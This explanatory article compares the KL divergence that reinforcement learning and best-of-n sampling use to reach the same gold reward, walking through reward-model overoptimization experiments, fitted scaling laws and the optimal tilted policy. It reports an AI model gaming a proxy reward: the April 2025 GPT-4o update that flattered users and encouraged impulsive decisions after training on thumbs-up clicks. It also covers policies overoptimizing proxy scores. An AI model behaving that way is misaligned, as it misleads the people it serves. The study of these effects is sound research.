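# Why reinforcement learning spends more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gold reward

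## What are best-of-n, gold reward and KL divergence?

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both use a score to get better answers out of a language model. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged. The model writes n answers to the same question, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Both methods start from the same model and can aim at the same score, so researchers compare how far each has moved from that model when it reaches a given quality. They usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence, or KL), a quantity from information theory. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that RL moves much further in KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

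KL is also used to limit RL training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's 2026 textbook, describes a penalty on KL from the starting model as the most popular safeguard against training a model too hard on its score. Anyone who sets such a penalty, or judges a method by its KL, has a reason to ask what RL's extra KL achieves.

### Policies and rewards

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. RL researchers call this distribution a policy. The initial policy is the model before optimization, and papers also call it the reference policy or the base policy.

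Human readers need time to judge whether a response has the qualities people want, such as helpfulness or accuracy, and optimization needs a great many judgements. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers picked the better of two summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their picks. Its score for a new summary was then used in place of the labellers' opinion. Such a score is called a proxy reward because the optimizer increases it as a substitute for what people want.

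A model can score well on the reward used to train it and still do poorly on the gold reward. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, using among other things a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives its early assessment that several changes combined to cause the problem. The clicks probably made it worse, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. A thumbs-up is decent evidence of a good answer, but it becomes less reliable when a model is trained to get more of them.

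Studying this precisely requires measuring the true goal as a number, and having humans judge every response from every version of a model would cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models' scores are the proxy rewards. The researchers optimized a proxy reward with RL and with best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward as they did so. They normalized the gold scores so that the initial policy averages zero and the variance is one.

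The gold reward, which comes from a 6-billion-parameter model, is the true reward only by stipulation. The model doesn't have to be a good judge of quality, because the experiment measures how its score changes when an optimizer maximizes a proxy, which is an imperfect copy of that score. The gold reward rises with the proxy up to a point, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

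### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses to a prompt from the initial policy, scores them with the proxy reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first. Only the order of the scores matters, and the result would be the same if the first response had scored 7 or 700.

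Best-of-n involves no training, but it still defines a new policy. Responses that score highly under the proxy are more common in its output than in the initial policy's, and we can ask how far the new distribution is from the initial one.

Best-of-n works well for such a simple method. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Best-of-64 beat the version of WebGPT trained with RL, perhaps in part because 64 attempts visit many more websites than one. The drawback is that each answer takes n answers' worth of computing at the time of use.

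### Policy-gradient training

The RL in these comparisons is policy-gradient training, which pays its computing bill in advance. It runs in a loop:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and let the current policy write responses to them.
2. Score each response with the proxy reward model.
3. Subtract an average score from each response's score. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for a response that did better than average and negative for one that did worse.
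4. Change the weights slightly, so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Go back to the first step with the changed policy.

The same four responses show the difference from best-of-n. Their average score is 0.425, which makes their advantages 0.275, −0.125, 0.075 and −0.225. Where best-of-4 would return the first response and forget the others, the training step makes the first a good deal more likely, nudges the third up, and pushes the second and fourth down. In symbols, the change in the weights θ from a response y to a prompt x is proportional to

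A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where A is the advantage, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability fastest. Lambert notes that such a run often takes thousands or even millions of batches. From the second batch on, the responses come from a policy that training has already altered, whereas best-of-n always draws from the initial policy, however large n is.

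Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was used in both the summarization work and the gold-reward experiments, adds a limit on each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer, related algorithm that is popular for training models to reason, computes the average in step 3 over several responses to the same prompt.

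PPO's limit applies relative to the policy that generated the latest batch. It slows the policy down, but many modest updates can still take it far from its starting point. In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert tells students not to confuse that recent policy with the frozen initial one. Developers who want to keep the policy close to the initial one add a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their RL experiments except those that tested the penalty.

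### KL divergence

Suppose a policy π₀ has become a new policy π. For any response y, the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) tells how many times more likely the response has become. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, over responses drawn from the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

with the sum running over all possible responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With many prompts, one computes it for each prompt and takes the mean.

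Suppose a model has only two possible responses, A and B. The initial policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and optimization shifts this to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The log-ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. Weighting each by its new probability and summing gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368.

KL divergence is measured here in nats because it uses the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A log-ratio of one nat means that a response has become e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and ten nats means about 22,000 times. OpenAI's account of Goodhart's law illustrates the unit with a procedure that samples from the initial policy until a response lands in some chosen set, then returns that response. The KL divergence of this procedure from the initial policy is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Accepting only the best 1% of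 responses therefore gives log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

KL divergence is not symmetric, although people often call it "KL distance". In the two-response example, swapping the policies gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. If the new policy always answers A, its KL divergence from the initial policy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the swapped divergence is infinite because the initial policy sometimes produces a response that the new one never does. If B is instead a response that the initial policy writes one time in a million and the new policy writes half the time, the divergence is about 6.2 nats, compared with 0.69 with the policies swapped.

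Comparisons of RL with best-of-n compute KL divergence as an average over the new policy's responses, the direction that Lambert calls reverse KL. This KL divergence rises little when the new policy stops giving answers that the initial policy gave often, but rises a lot when it starts giving answers that the initial policy hardly ever gave. For a trained model, researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the model, computing the log-probability of each under both the trained and the initial model, and averaging the differences.

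### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n needs no such estimate, because its KL follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues took this formula from an appendix to the summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues, and it has since become standard. The number of samples is the only thing in it: the prompt, the language model and the reward model all drop out. (Strictly it is an upper bound, close to exact when no single response is likely, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024).)

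The first term arises because best-of-n roughly picks from the top 1/n of the initial policy's responses, which by the rule for chosen sets would give a KL divergence of log n nats. The actual divergence is smaller because best-of-n has no sharp cutoff. A response at the very top of the ranking becomes n times as likely, since it is selected whenever it is drawn. A response slightly lower down is sometimes drawn alongside a better one, so its probability rises by a smaller factor. Averaged over the selected responses, the log-ratio is (n − 1)/n below log n, a difference of nearly one nat when n is large.

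| n | log n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.0 |

KL divergence grows very slowly with n. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times the work and adds about four nats. In practice this confines best-of-n to the low end of the KL scale, which OpenAI calls the method's main limitation.

### Reading a plot of reward against KL

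Researchers customarily compare methods on a plot with KL from the initial policy on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, as Beirami and colleagues note. Every curve starts at the left edge, where the policy is still the initial policy and the KL is zero. Each point on a best-of-n curve corresponds to one value of n. Each point on an RL curve is a snapshot of the model during training. KL kept rising throughout the runs of Gao and colleagues, so points further right on their RL curves come from later in training.

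The paper's main figure shows best-of-n in one panel and RL in another. Each size of proxy reward model has a dashed line for proxy reward and a solid line for gold reward. The dashed lines keep climbing, while the solid lines flatten and many turn down.

The axes can mislead readers in two ways. The panels cover different ranges of KL, so curves that look alike can be far apart in nats. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, puts the KL in the RL panel at roughly ten times that in the best-of-n panel. The horizontal axis also shows the square root of KL, so 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats are equally spaced, and a tenfold difference in KL looks like a little more than a threefold one.

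With both solid curves on the same axes, a horizontal line at some level of gold reward shows how much KL each method needs to reach it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the line meets the best-of-n curve at 4 nats and the RL curve at 40. Both policies then give equally good answers by the gold standard, but RL has used ten times the KL. A vertical line gives the KL-matched comparison. At 4 nats, the RL curve is below the best-of-n curve because RL doesn't reach the same gold reward until 40 nats.

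## How large is the gap, and who has measured it?

Gao and colleagues write that RL is "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-n, both in raising the gold reward and in overoptimizing, but they plot the gap without giving a number for it. Lambert's "roughly ten times" compares the two panels of that graph, not two policies with the same gold reward. It is still usable as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The curves come from one group, which used one RL algorithm and language models of the GPT-3 generation.

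### The 2022 experiment

The initial policies were GPT-3 models, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few. The researchers first trained them to imitate human-written answers from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on models that follow instructions. They added no noise to the gold model's labels. In the main runs, they trained each proxy model on 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs and held back the rest for testing. They left most of PPO's settings at their defaults and warn that other settings might give different trends.

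In one of their examples, the prompt is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy model is small, with 12 million parameters. The proxy's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, so even the gold model ranks the pothole above the sponge. The proxy score rises with n, while the gold score falls and then rises. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

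### The two fitted laws

Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the average gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Both formulas describe a reward that rises and then falls. The coefficients α and β differ for each method and proxy model, with α governing the early rise and β the later decline. The researchers plot the fitted values but do not list them. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), or a KL of (α/(2β))². For RL, it is at log d = α/β − 1, or a KL of exp(2α/β − 2).

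The exponential makes the location of RL's peak very sensitive to the proxy model. Larger proxy models had a smaller β under both methods, and under RL the same α fit all of them. Suppose α/β is 3 for an RL run, so that the gold reward peaks at e⁴ ≈ 55 nats. If β falls by a tenth, the peak moves to about 106 nats. The same fall in β increases the KL at the best-of-n peak by only 23%. The ratio between the KL at the two peaks therefore changes with the proxy model, and no single multiple describes the gap.

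Under these formulas, the two methods' gold reward curves also differ in shape when each is scaled to its own peak. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gold reward as a fraction of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for RL, whatever α and β are.

| KL as a multiple of the method's own peak KL | Best-of-n: share of peak gold gain | RL: share of peak gold gain |
|---|---|---|
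| 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

At four times the KL at which each method's gold reward peaks, best-of-n has lost all of its gain, while RL retains 61% of its peak gain. So RL overoptimizes more slowly, even after accounting for its later peak.

The evidence for the best-of-n law is stronger than for the RL law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the new scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the RL law by trying several formulas on the data, and tested it by fitting the low-KL part of each run and extrapolating to the rest. Its slope is infinite at zero KL, which would put RL ahead of best-of-n at very small KL, and the researchers doubt that the formula holds there. They kept it because a version with log(1 +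 d) in place of log d, which has a finite slope at zero, extrapolated much worse.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but under each method the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. This is weak evidence that the gap persists across model sizes, since it comes from only two sizes.

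How large the gap sounds also depends on the unit. In the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning version of their paper, Gao and colleagues began calling √KL, instead of KL, the resource that an optimizer spends, which makes the same gap sound much smaller. They explained in an online discussion of the paper that they had put KL on the axis mostly because earlier work had measured RL that way.

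### From KL to proxy reward, and from proxy reward to gold

Optimizing against the proxy reward increases KL divergence, and part of the gain in proxy reward carries over to the gold reward. RL could need more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward because it gains less proxy reward per unit of KL, or because less of that gain carries over.

Gao and colleagues separated the two possibilities by plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. RL and best-of-n look much more alike on this plot, but their curves don't quite coincide, so the gap doesn't come entirely from RL using more KL to reach the same proxy reward. Early on, RL has the larger difference between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold reward, which accounts for part of the early gap. Later the order reverses, and RL peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

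Because of the later peak, the gap can't be stated as a ratio for every gold reward. For gold rewards above the best-of-n peak, no value of n is enough with that proxy model, so there is no best-of-n KL to divide by. RL uses more KL than best-of-n for the rewards that both methods reach, but it also reaches some that best-of-n did not reach in this experiment.

Most of the gap, then, arises because RL needs more KL to reach the same proxy reward. Under both methods, the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to √KL. If it equals k√KL, the KL needed for a given proxy reward is proportional to 1/k², so k need only be about 3.2 times as large for best-of-n as for RL to produce a tenfold gap. The proportionality is only approximate, since the best-of-n proxy curve bends slightly and the researchers never found a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

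PPO maximizes the proxy reward, yet it uses far more KL per unit of proxy reward than best-of-n, which only sorts samples. Errors in the proxy model can't explain most of this gap, because they affect how much gold reward comes with a given proxy reward, not how much KL it takes to reach that proxy reward. These errors still matter. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, RL gained more proxy reward for a given KL, but gold reward did not measurably improve.

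### The human-judged precedent

Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they saw visually similar results on WebGPT, the web-browsing model. An earlier OpenAI paper, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), compared the two methods using human judges. The team started from a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers, then optimized against it with PPO and with best-of-64.

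Compared with the baseline's answers, judges preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the RL model's answers 58% of the time. The WebGPT reward scale defines a difference in score as the log-odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other. On that scale, best-of-64 improved on the baseline by 0.75, more than twice the RL model's improvement of 0.32.

Nakano and colleagues offer four possible reasons:

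- Best-of-64 uses far more computing for each answer.
- The web is unpredictable, and best-of-64 can judge with hindsight what its many visits turned up.
- The reward model learned mainly from answers by the imitation-trained model and by best-of-n. That may have made it harder for best-of-n to overoptimize than for RL.
- RL requires tuning of its settings, and best-of-n does not.

Hindsight about websites can't explain the gap in the experiment of Gao and colleagues, where the model answers a prompt without looking anything up. The reward model's training data could still put RL at a disadvantage, since their proxy models also learned from responses sampled before RL had changed the policy. But RL reached the higher peak gold reward there, so this disadvantage cannot have been decisive. Tuning could skew any comparison of this kind, for or against RL. In WebGPT, careful tuning of the imitation-trained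 baseline removed much of the advantage that RL had first appeared to have over it.

Running best-of-n on the RL model gave little improvement over running it on the baseline. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is because RL and best-of-n optimize against the same reward model, which RL in particular easily overoptimizes, and because RL makes the policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n has less to choose from.

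The comparison did not match the two methods on KL. Best-of-64 has a KL of at most about 3.2 nats by the standard formula, while the RL model's KL depended on a per-token penalty. The win rates show which method gave people better answers in this setting, but not how much KL either one needed for a given improvement. The curves of Gao and colleagues provide that information.

### A second group's RL runs

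Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran both methods at Google on different models and with human preference data. They mainly wanted to test whether a group of reward models resists overoptimization better than a single one. They trained T5 reward models in three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and used them to optimize summaries of Reddit posts and a helpful assistant's replies. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the results, as the gold model did in the earlier work.

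Gao and colleagues built their RL curves from snapshots taken during training. These snapshots may not be the best policies available at their KL, because longer training could find better ones at the same KL. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this objection against another study that used snapshots. They instead trained a separate PPO policy roughly to convergence for each strength of KL penalty, and they still report that RL led to much higher KL than best-of-n.

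That statement is about how much KL each method used, and the amounts were bound to differ because best-of-n stopped at n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for the assistant, which caps its KL at about 3.2 and 2.5 nats. RL had no such cap, and much of its extra KL came with extra reward. The next table gives the T5-XXL score for best-of-n and for the highest-scoring RL run when a single reward model guided both.

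| Task | Size of guiding reward model | Best-of-n | Highest-scoring RL run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (n = 64) | 220 million | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Summaries (n = 64) | 770 million | 0.28 | 1.51 |
| Summaries (n = 64) | 3 billion | 0.59 | 1.73 |
| Assistant (n = 32) | 220 million | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| Assistant (n = 32) | 770 million | 0.73 | 1.83 |
| Assistant (n = 32) | 3 billion | 0.81 | 2.32 |

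In five of the six cases, RL ended with a much higher score than best-of-n, consistent with the higher gold peak that Gao and colleagues saw. The exception was the smallest reward model on summaries. At all five penalty strengths, RL fell short of the score that best-of-64 reached within 3.2 nats, and with the weakest penalty its score fell to −1.78. When the proxy is poor, RL may overoptimize before it catches up with best-of-n.

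One pair of policies has similar T5-XXL scores. On the assistant task with the largest reward model, the RL run with the strongest penalty scored 0.76 and best-of-32 scored 0.81. But Eisenstein and colleagues plot the KL of their RL runs without listing the values, and they did not set out to measure the gap.

T5-XXL is also a less reliable measure of answer quality than Gao and colleagues' gold model, whose scores were correct by definition. T5-XXL was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it probably shares some of their mistakes. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare the answers. By this measure, more of the RL policies got worse as their KL rose, which suggests that T5-XXL had scored the RL policies too high.

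### What later gold-reward experiments repeat

Researchers have since repeated parts of the 2022 experiment with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most thorough repeat of the best-of-n half. Its gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the one used in 2022. The proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which takes best-of-n to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

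Aouad and colleagues measured how the best attainable gold reward grows with the number of comparisons, M. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in best-of-n's peak gold reward. The fit was almost identical, at 99.1%, when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the initial policy's responses so that each one's probability grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Tilting is the ideal solution of RL with a KL penalty, but the researchers computed it by reweighting the same 8,192 responses and left policy training to future work. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much KL divergence PPO would have used on these models.

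More recent measurements of trained policies cover direct alignment methods, which adjust a policy straight from preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling loop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward and found that the RL law, d(α − β log d), also fits these methods. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. This suggests that the law's shape applies to trained policies more broadly, not only to those trained with PPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also studied direct alignment, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a synthetic gold reward and estimating KL by sampling. Neither paper includes a best-of-n curve for comparison.

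The claim that best-of-n beats RL at equal KL is now routinely cited. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) supports it with the 2022 experiment and with work on Controlled Decoding, a method that steers generation with an estimate of the reward. This evidence reasonably supports the direction of the gap. Gao and colleagues saw it on two tasks, and researchers at Google also found much higher KL for RL, using different models, different data and finished training runs.

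The size of the gap is less well established. None of these later works trains a policy with RL and compares its KL with that of best-of-n at the same independent gold reward. They also don't test the finding that most of the gap arises because RL needs more KL to reach the same proxy reward, which would require plotting both methods' proxy and gold scores together. The original comparison used PPO at near-default settings for RL, and the newer measurements compare PPO and GRPO with a theoretical limit instead of best-of-n.

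## What is the least KL that a given reward can cost?

RL could use more KL than best-of-n because RL is inefficient or because best-of-n is unusually efficient. We can tell which by comparing both with the least KL that any policy needs to reach the same average proxy reward. This minimum has an exact formula. Best-of-n comes close to the minimum, but trained policies so far have not.

### The policy that spends least

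Exponential tilting, which reweights the initial policy's responses by their reward, has the formula

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

r(y) is the proxy reward of response y. The constant Z, the average of exp(r/λ) over the initial policy's responses, makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy barely changes when the positive number λ is large, and nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response as λ approaches zero.

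Lambert's four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the initial policy writes each of them a quarter of the time, tilting with λ = 0.2 changes their probabilities to 0.63, 0.09, 0.23 and 0.05. This raises the average score from 0.425 to 0.594, with a KL divergence of 0.39 nats from the initial policy. A cruder policy can reach the same average by writing the top response 71% of the time and the other three equally often, but its KL divergence is 0.46 nats. It is higher because the cruder policy gives the response that scores 0.5 no more probability than the one that scores 0.2.

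The proof that tilting is optimal is short. Take any policy π and average log(π/π_λ) over its responses. Substituting the formula for π_λ and rearranging gives

E[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ),

where E[r] is the average reward of π. The left side is what KL-penalized RL maximizes. On the right, the first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero for the tilted policy and negative for any other. The tilted policy is therefore the unique maximum. No other policy with the same KL can match its reward, because that would put the left side at the maximum too. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove the same result for a fixed KL budget.

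The equation also shows that if π has the same average reward as π_λ, its KL from the initial policy exceeds the minimum by exactly KL(π ‖ π_λ), which is 0.07 nats for the cruder policy above. Any change that training makes beyond the tilt adds to this excess. This includes within-reward KL, which comes from changing the relative probabilities of responses with the same proxy reward. Tilting adds no within-reward KL because it multiplies the probabilities of equally scored responses by the same factor.

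A perfect optimizer of the KL-penalized objective would reach the tilted policy, so it would need no more KL than best-of-n for the same proxy reward. If RL with a KL penalty needs more, training has not reached the optimum of that objective.

This argument doesn't fully cover the main runs of Gao and colleagues, which had no KL penalty. Without one, the best possible policy always returns the top-scoring response, however improbable it was at the start, and the objective doesn't depend on how much KL the policy accumulates during training. Their runs with a penalty gained more proxy reward for a given KL, as the theory predicts.

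The tilted policy is easy to write down but hard to sample from. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. RL trains the model's weights to approximate the tilted policy. Policies trained to imitate best-of-n provide some evidence on whether a network can represent such a policy.

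### The cost when rewards are normally distributed

The minimum KL is easiest to calculate when the initial policy's rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution. Tilting then shifts the mean and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged. Raising the mean reward by δ standard deviations requires λ = σ/δ and a KL of δ²/2 nats, so doubling the gain quadruples the KL.

For best-of-n, the gain is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution. The next table compares the KL of best-of-n with the least KL that could produce the same gain.

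| n | Gain in standard deviations | KL of best-of-n | Least KL for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 |

Best-of-n uses 20% more KL than the minimum needed for the same average score at n = 4, and 12% more at n = 1,000. The excess arises because best-of-n also narrows the spread of scores, which increases KL without raising the average. The scores of best-of-64 have a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 1 for the tilted policy.

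A perfect RL run would therefore match the reward of best-of-64 with about 0.4 nats less KL. A policy that needed ten times the KL of best-of-64, about 32 nats, would be using it for a gain that is possible with 2.75.

Solving the formula for the gain gives a maximum of σ√(2·KL) for a given KL. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no algorithm can exceed this limit if the initial policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Only heavier tails, which make very high scores less rare, would allow a larger gain.

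Aouad and colleagues give a short proof for normally distributed rewards, which amounts to dropping the last term of the equation for penalized reward. The gain is then at most λ·KL + σ²/(2λ) for every positive λ. Minimizing this bound over λ shows that the gain is at most σ√(2·KL).

Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL under both methods, which matches the square root here. RL's curve thus has about the same shape as the optimal curve but a smaller coefficient. Under the normal model, best-of-64 achieves 93% of the highest gain possible at its KL. If RL needs ten times as much KL as best-of-n for the same gain, it achieves only about 30% of the highest gain possible at its own KL.

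### Why best-of-n comes so close

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so we can replace each score with its percentile rank x among the initial policy's responses, where x runs from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank x by n·xⁿ⁻¹. Near the top of the ranking, xⁿ⁻¹ is almost equal to exp(−(n − 1)(1 − x)), so best-of-n is very nearly exponential tilting with rank in place of reward.

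If the goal is average rank, best-of-n uses almost the least KL possible. The formulas for the two policies give an excess of at most about 0.02 nats, at n = 3, and only 0.0001 nats at n = 64.

Khalaf and colleagues get closer still at small n by making the number of samples random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and takes the best of that many responses. Varying the Poisson mean gives a continuous range of policies, whereas ordinary best-of-n gives only one policy for each whole number n. In their numerical comparison, Best-of-Poisson's KL was never more than 0.007 nats above that of the tilted policy with the same average reward.

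This result assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed. Khalaf and colleagues argue that this assumption loses little generality, since one can always convert scores to percentiles. The conversion leaves the KL of best-of-n unchanged, but it changes the goal from raising the average reward to raising the average percentile. Moving from the 98th percentile to the 99.9th adds little to the average percentile but may add a lot to the average reward. The KL of best-of-64 therefore exceeds the minimum by 0.43 nats for a normally distributed reward and by almost nothing for a uniform one.

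Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They make two strong assumptions, that the language model is memoryless (it draws every token independently from the same distribution) and that the reward is linear (a sum of separate scores for the tokens). They let the response length m grow and increase n as exp(mδ), which allows a budget of δ nats per token. The KL per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy then goes to zero.

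The theorem divides the total difference by m, so that difference can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the length. Similarly, in the normal case, the excess rises from 0.43 to 0.66 nats between n = 64 and n = 1,000 but shrinks as a share of the total. The theorem also requires n to grow exponentially with the length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response requires about 22,000 samples.

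Real language models are not memoryless, so the theorem suggests that the two policies are close for them but doesn't prove it. Yang and colleagues also tested randomly generated distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy stayed within 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and with fewer than ten it stayed below 0.5 nats. The difference for a normal reward at n = 64 lies near the top of that range, so how close best-of-n comes to the tilted policy depends on the distribution of rewards.

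Mroueh gives a bound that holds at finite n for rewards between −M and M. The bound contains the factor exp(2M/λ), which becomes very large as the tilt gets stronger, so it guarantees little under heavy optimization.

### Spending KL where it buys most

The comparison so far covers a single prompt. Across many prompts, best-of-n is at a disadvantage because it uses the same KL on every prompt, except where its KL formula is a loose upper bound.

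Plots of reward against KL average both quantities over prompts. As Mroueh sets out, the policy with the highest average reward for a given average KL is a tilt with the same λ for every prompt. If rewards are normal, the KL on a prompt is σ²/(2λ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the reference policy's responses to that prompt, so KL is larger on prompts whose responses vary more in score.

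Suppose the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. Best-of-64 uses 3.17 nats of KL on each prompt and raises the reward by 2.34 on average. The shared tilt gives the same average gain with 0.44 nats on the first half and 3.95 on the second, for an average of 2.20. This is almost a third less than best-of-64 uses, compared with 13% less when all prompts had the same standard deviation.

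KL-penalized RL gets this advantage from its objective, which applies one penalty across all prompts and so lets the policy change more on some than on others. Differences between prompts should therefore help RL in the comparison with best-of-n, which makes its higher KL harder to explain.

### How far PPO and GRPO fall short

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured the shortfall on real models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, plotting reward against KL for best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and the optimal policy. For this they needed the reward-KL frontier, the highest reward attainable at each amount of KL, without assuming that rewards are normally distributed.

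They start from an exact formula for the gain from tilting:

gain = λ · [KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π_λ)].

The sum in brackets, which adds the KL in both directions, is called the Jeffreys divergence. To derive the formula, we solve the definition of the tilted policy for the reward, which gives r = λ log(π_λ/π₀) + λ log Z. We then average this over the tilted policy's responses and subtract its average over the initial policy's responses, which cancels the λ log Z terms.

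When the reward is normally distributed, the optimal gain does grow as √KL. The KL is then δ²/2 in each direction and λ is σ/δ, so the formula gives a gain of σδ, or σ√(2KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore go too far when they present the formula as a disproof of the square-root law. The formula is more general than that law because it is also exact for every other reward distribution, where the square root is at best an upper limit.

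As it stands, the formula requires the tilted policy, which nobody can easily sample from. The researchers therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the initial policy, between a response's reward and the factor by which tilting multiplies its probability. This leads to an estimator that needs no training:

1. Draw many responses to a prompt from the initial policy and score them.
2. Choose a λ and give each response the weight exp(r/λ), divided by the average of these weights.
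3. Subtract the plain average reward from the weighted average reward. The difference is the estimated gain.
4. Divide the weighted average reward by λ and subtract the logarithm of the average of exp(r/λ). This gives the estimated KL.
5. Repeat with other values of λ to trace the frontier.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied λ from 0.01 to 10. About 1,000 responses gave nearly the same curve over most of its length, but with only 10 or 100, the estimated limit was too low.

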